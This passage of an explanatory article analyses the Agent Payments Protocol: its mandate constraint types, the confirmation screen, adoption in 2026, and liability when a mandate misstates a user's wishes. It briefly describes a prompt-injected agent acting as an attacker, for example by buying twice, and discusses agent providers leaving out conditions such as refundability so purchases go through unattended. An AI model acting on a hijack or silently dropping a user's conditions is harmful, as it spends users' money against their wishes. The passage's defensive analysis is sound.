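6. The credential provider, such as a digital wallet that holds the user's card details, checks the payment against the user's conditions. If it fits, the provider releases a payment credential for this purchase.
7. The merchant checks the items against the checkout mandate, its payment processor checks that the payment belongs to this checkout, and the sale goes through.

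The checks in the last two steps must run in ordinary code, outside any model. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which text on a web page hijacks a model, so it treats every agent as a potential attacker. A hijacked agent might still choose bad seats, but it could not raise the signed price limit.

The protection against buying twice is weaker. An agent must wait until one attempt has failed before it uses the same open mandate again, but a hijacked agent might not wait. Payment companies can reject overlapping attempts but are not required to.

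In the first step, the agent works out what the user wants. Exactly how it does this is "outside of the scope of this specification" in version 0.2, so the user's review of the screen in step 2 is the only check on the translation.

### Ten types of constraint

The conditions in an open mandate come from a fixed list. AP2's *Checkout Mandate* defines the first two in the table, and AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines the other eight.

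| Constraint | What the code checks |
|---|---|
| Allowed merchants | Whether the shop is on a list |
| Line items | Whether the product IDs and quantities match the listed options |
| Amount range | Whether the payment lies between a minimum and a maximum |
| Budget | Whether all payments under the mandate stay within a total |
| Agent recurrence | How often the agent reuses the mandate |
| Allowed payees | Whether the recipient of the money is on a list |
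| Allowed payment instruments | Whether the card or account is on a list |
| Allowed payment initiation providers | Whether the company that starts the payment is on a list |
| Execution date | Whether the payment date falls within a set period |
| Reference | Whether the payment belongs to the linked checkout mandate |

Only part of the concert request fits into these types.

| What the user said | What a mandate can contain | What is missing |
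|---|---|---|
| "Good seats" | The IDs of seats the agent considers good | Any test of whether they are good |
| "Under 300 dollars" | A maximum payment of 299.99 dollars | Whether the user meant each seat or both |
| "Refundable" | Nothing | The whole requirement |
| "Nothing risky" | A list of approved shops | Every other kind of risk |

The price limit works best, but the agent still has to interpret it because the amount range applies to the whole payment. If the user meant 300 dollars per seat, the agent has to write a maximum of just under 600 dollars for the pair. Two seats at 290 dollars each with 40 dollars in fees would cost 620 dollars, so the credential provider would refuse a purchase the user might well have wanted.

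A line-item constraint for "good seats" depends on product IDs, which the merchant may not publish until the tickets go on sale. The agent could leave out this constraint, since constraints are optional, but then the mandate would allow any seat at that venue, even for a different concert. The protocol's documentation gives a similar example of a user who wants two tickets "close to the main stage" for at most 1,000 dollars. The amount range can express the price limit, but no constraint covers distance to the stage.

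The lack of a constraint on refundability is more surprising, because the information is often available. In the documentation's sample purchase, a pair of trainers for 199 dollars, the merchant's signed checkout includes the words "30-day returns", but no constraint refers to them. An agent could list only seats that it believes are refundable, but neither the merchant nor the credential provider would check whether they are.

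The constraints also fit a limit of "200 euros a week" less well than their names suggest. A budget adds up everything the agent spends under one mandate, and the specification doesn't mention a weekly reset. A weekly frequency requires purchases to be about a week apart. Combining the two allows one purchase a week until the total reaches 200 euros, and none after that. To get the intended rule, the agent has to request an on-demand mandate that has a 200-euro budget and expires after a week, and the user has to sign a new one every week.

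Units could also cause errors. The specification defines the amount range in whole cents, but its example gives a maximum of 100.50, which would be about one dollar if the program read it as cents. It gives no unit for budgets, only an example of 1000.00. As with the refund rule, confusing cents with dollars could make the signed limit a hundred times too high.

### Cool red shoes

The first version of the protocol handled vague requests differently. According to AP2's *Core Concepts*, a user who was going to be away signed an "intent mandate", which included the agent's understanding of the request in plain language. In AP2's example, the description is "I'd like some cool red shoes in my size". The merchant and product code fields are empty, a refundability field is set to true, and the mandate expires at a set time.

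The example has no price limit and doesn't require the user to confirm the final basket. According to *mandate.rs* on docs.rs, an outside implementation of the first version, this setting lets an agent buy without further approval once the conditions are satisfied. No ordinary program can decide whether shoes are cool, and the mandate doesn't include the user's size. An agent could have paid $900 for a refundable pair of red shoes without breaking any condition that code could check.

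| | First version | Version 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| "Cool" | Stays in the text, but code cannot check it | Becomes a list of product IDs |
| "In my size" | Stays in the text, without the size | Becomes part of the product ID |
| Refundable | Has its own field | Has no constraint |
| Highest price | Has no field in the example | Has a constraint |

Version 0.2 protects better against a hijacked agent because every condition in it is precise enough for code to enforce. But the merchant and the payment company no longer receive a description of what the user wanted, so they can't check whether the agent chose the right product IDs. A mandate could include both the typed constraints and the user's original sentence, with code enforcing the constraints and the sentence available if someone later disputes the purchase.

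### When the merchant cannot check a condition

Developers can add new constraint types if they specify a name, the data fields and how a program should evaluate them. For example, a group of ticket sellers could define "refundable until seven days before the event", but other merchants' programs wouldn't recognise it.

AP2's *Agent Authorization* sensibly requires a program that doesn't recognize a constraint to treat it as failed and return an "unresolved_constraint" error. The agent can then bring the user back to approve the finished basket or send them to an ordinary checkout. The merchant returns the same error if it knows the constraint but cannot tell whether the purchase satisfies it. If the purchase clearly breaks a constraint, the merchant returns "invalid_mandate" and that attempt ends.

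A merchant can also bring the user back into the transaction when a request is too vague, such as when it doesn't name a specific product. That would help with a request for "good seats", although a merchant who wants to sell seats has little reason to do it.

The error works only for conditions in the mandate. If the agent includes "refundable" as a constraint and the merchant doesn't recognize it, the user gets a message at midnight, but if the agent leaves it out, the purchase goes through while the user sleeps. Companies that provide shopping agents may prefer the second result, since the concert could sell out before the user wakes up and answers. A provider that cared about translating the user's preferences faithfully would include the constraint anyway and warn the user that it might cause an interruption.

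### The screen

The trusted surface might show "two tickets, City Arena, up to $299.99, valid until 9 am" when the user also asked for refundable tickets. Every item shown is correct, so the user has to remember the refund condition and notice that it's missing. A missing condition is probably harder to spot than a wrong number. The documentation requires the agent to repeat back its understanding of what to buy, which may help, but an agent that has overlooked a condition will probably leave it out of its summary too.

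Fewer than half of the people in the Gambling Commission's test could apply the definition of one deposit limit. A mandate can combine several limits, and the user may be reading them on a phone, late at night and in a hurry. But a price cap is easier to understand than a net deposit limit, and people may read more carefully when they are about to pay.

The screen can also leave out details the user needs to see. In the sample mandate for the trainers, the product ID ends in "womens_9_0", but the title is "SuperShoe Limited Edition Gold". The merchant's program checks only the ID. If the screen displayed only the title, a user who takes a size 8 would see nothing wrong, and the merchant would correctly accept an order for a size 9.

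The text on the screen and the mandate can be separate pieces of data. In one sample request, the agent sends the trusted surface a description of the purchase, a rabbit for 150 dollars, together with a mandate for 15,000 cents. These amounts match, and the protocol requires the surface to show the contents of the mandate. But a badly written surface could display the description and sign the mandate without comparing them, so it could show 150 dollars and sign for 1,500. The company that provides the agent may run the surface itself, as long as the agent cannot reach the signing key.

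A better screen would describe a purchase that the mandate allows but the user might not want, such as "The agent may buy non-refundable tickets. Is that all right?" This is similar to the counterexamples from policy checking. A user can answer the question without remembering the original request word for word.

### Adoption in late 2026

AP2 is still at an early stage. The sample agents in its documentation use mock payment companies, and the documentation describes purchases that users fully delegate to agents as something for the near future. Google's *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* announced version 0.2 and the protocol's handover to the FIDO Alliance, the industry association behind passkeys.

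The FIDO Alliance (2026) announced in April that its payments working group, chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa, would develop AP2 further, so the protocol's list of constraints may well change. The group is starting from version 0.2 and Verifiable Intent, which Mastercard developed with Google. Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, says AP2 sets out how to define and pass on a user's authorisation, while Verifiable Intent gives banks, card networks and merchants a common way to prove it. Verifiable Intent also helps merchants decide whether to ask for extra confirmation in purchases made without the user, according to The Paypers' *Mastercard introduces Verifiable Intent co-developed with Google*.

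Kaushik warns that without coordination, protocols will represent consent and constraints differently. British gambling sites had a similar problem when they used "deposit limit" to mean different things. McConvey (2026) reports in *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* that the three companies are trying to make their systems work together. PYMNTS, in *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026), expects that no single protocol will win.

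Shops also don't have to support mandates. According to *AP2 Mandates*, part of a wider shopping standard called the Universal Commerce Protocol, the mandates apply only if both the business and the shopping platform support them. So a user cannot assume that every shop will check their limits.

The card industry is working separately on limits that cover several purchases. In September, EMVCo (2026), which maintains the technical specifications for card payments, published a draft framework for "Intent Services", a shared record that companies could consult to interpret a customer's authorisation in the same way. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* gives the example of a 300-dollar monthly limit on groceries. The first three purchases fit, but a fourth could exceed the limit even though the card is valid and the shop has done nothing wrong. A shared record would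 help companies apply the same running total, though somebody would still have to register the right limit.

Many consumers are not ready to delegate payment. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that 56% of consumers would let an agent search for and compare products, but only 37% would let it authorise payments.

### Who pays for a wrong mandate

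Suppose the agent buys two non-refundable tickets for 280 dollars and the user then falls ill. The user never wanted non-refundable tickets, but the signed mandate allowed them.

AP2 provides evidence for disputes but leaves others to set the procedure and decide who bears the loss. A card network, for example, can compare the signed checkout mandate with the customer's complaint, which works well for some disputes but badly for this one.

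| What went wrong | What the signed records show |
|---|---|
| The agent paid 350 dollars under a limit of 299.99 | The credential provider approved a payment it should have refused |
| The merchant charged more than its signed checkout | The merchant broke its own offer |
| The mandate left out "refundable" | Every check passed, and the user signed |

In the last case, the evidence favours everyone except the user. The user's conversation with the agent would support their account, but it isn't part of the mandate, and the protocol aims to keep such conversations private. The user may have to get a copy of the conversation from the company whose agent made the mistake.

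Merchants can fairly argue that they should be able to rely on the signature, because they cannot know what a customer told an agent. Few would accept agents' orders if customers could cancel them by saying afterwards that they wanted something else. The agent's provider has a weaker case, because its software translated the user's wishes into the mandate and could have asked about refunds before the user signed. The provider might reply that the user could have read the mandate. ESMA does not let investment firms shift responsibility to their clients in this way. AP2 has no comparable rule for agent providers, although consumer law in some countries may.

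The Agentic Risk Standard, proposed in 2026, would compensate users financially. It is hard to decide what should trigger a payment in any compensation scheme. A scheme that pays only when an agent breaks its mandate would give nothing to the user with the concert tickets. If it pays when the mandate differs from the user's request, somebody has to read the conversation and decide what the user meant, and an instruction like "nothing risky" could support a claim against almost any purchase that turned out badly.

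The second kind of scheme would at least give the agent's provider a reason to translate carefully. Suppose that one ticket order in 50 goes wrong because of a missing condition and costs the user 280 dollars. Compensating users would then cost the provider an average of 5.60 dollars per order. If asking "Do the tickets have to be refundable?" prevented half of these mistakes, the provider would save 2.80 dollars per order, so it would probably ask.
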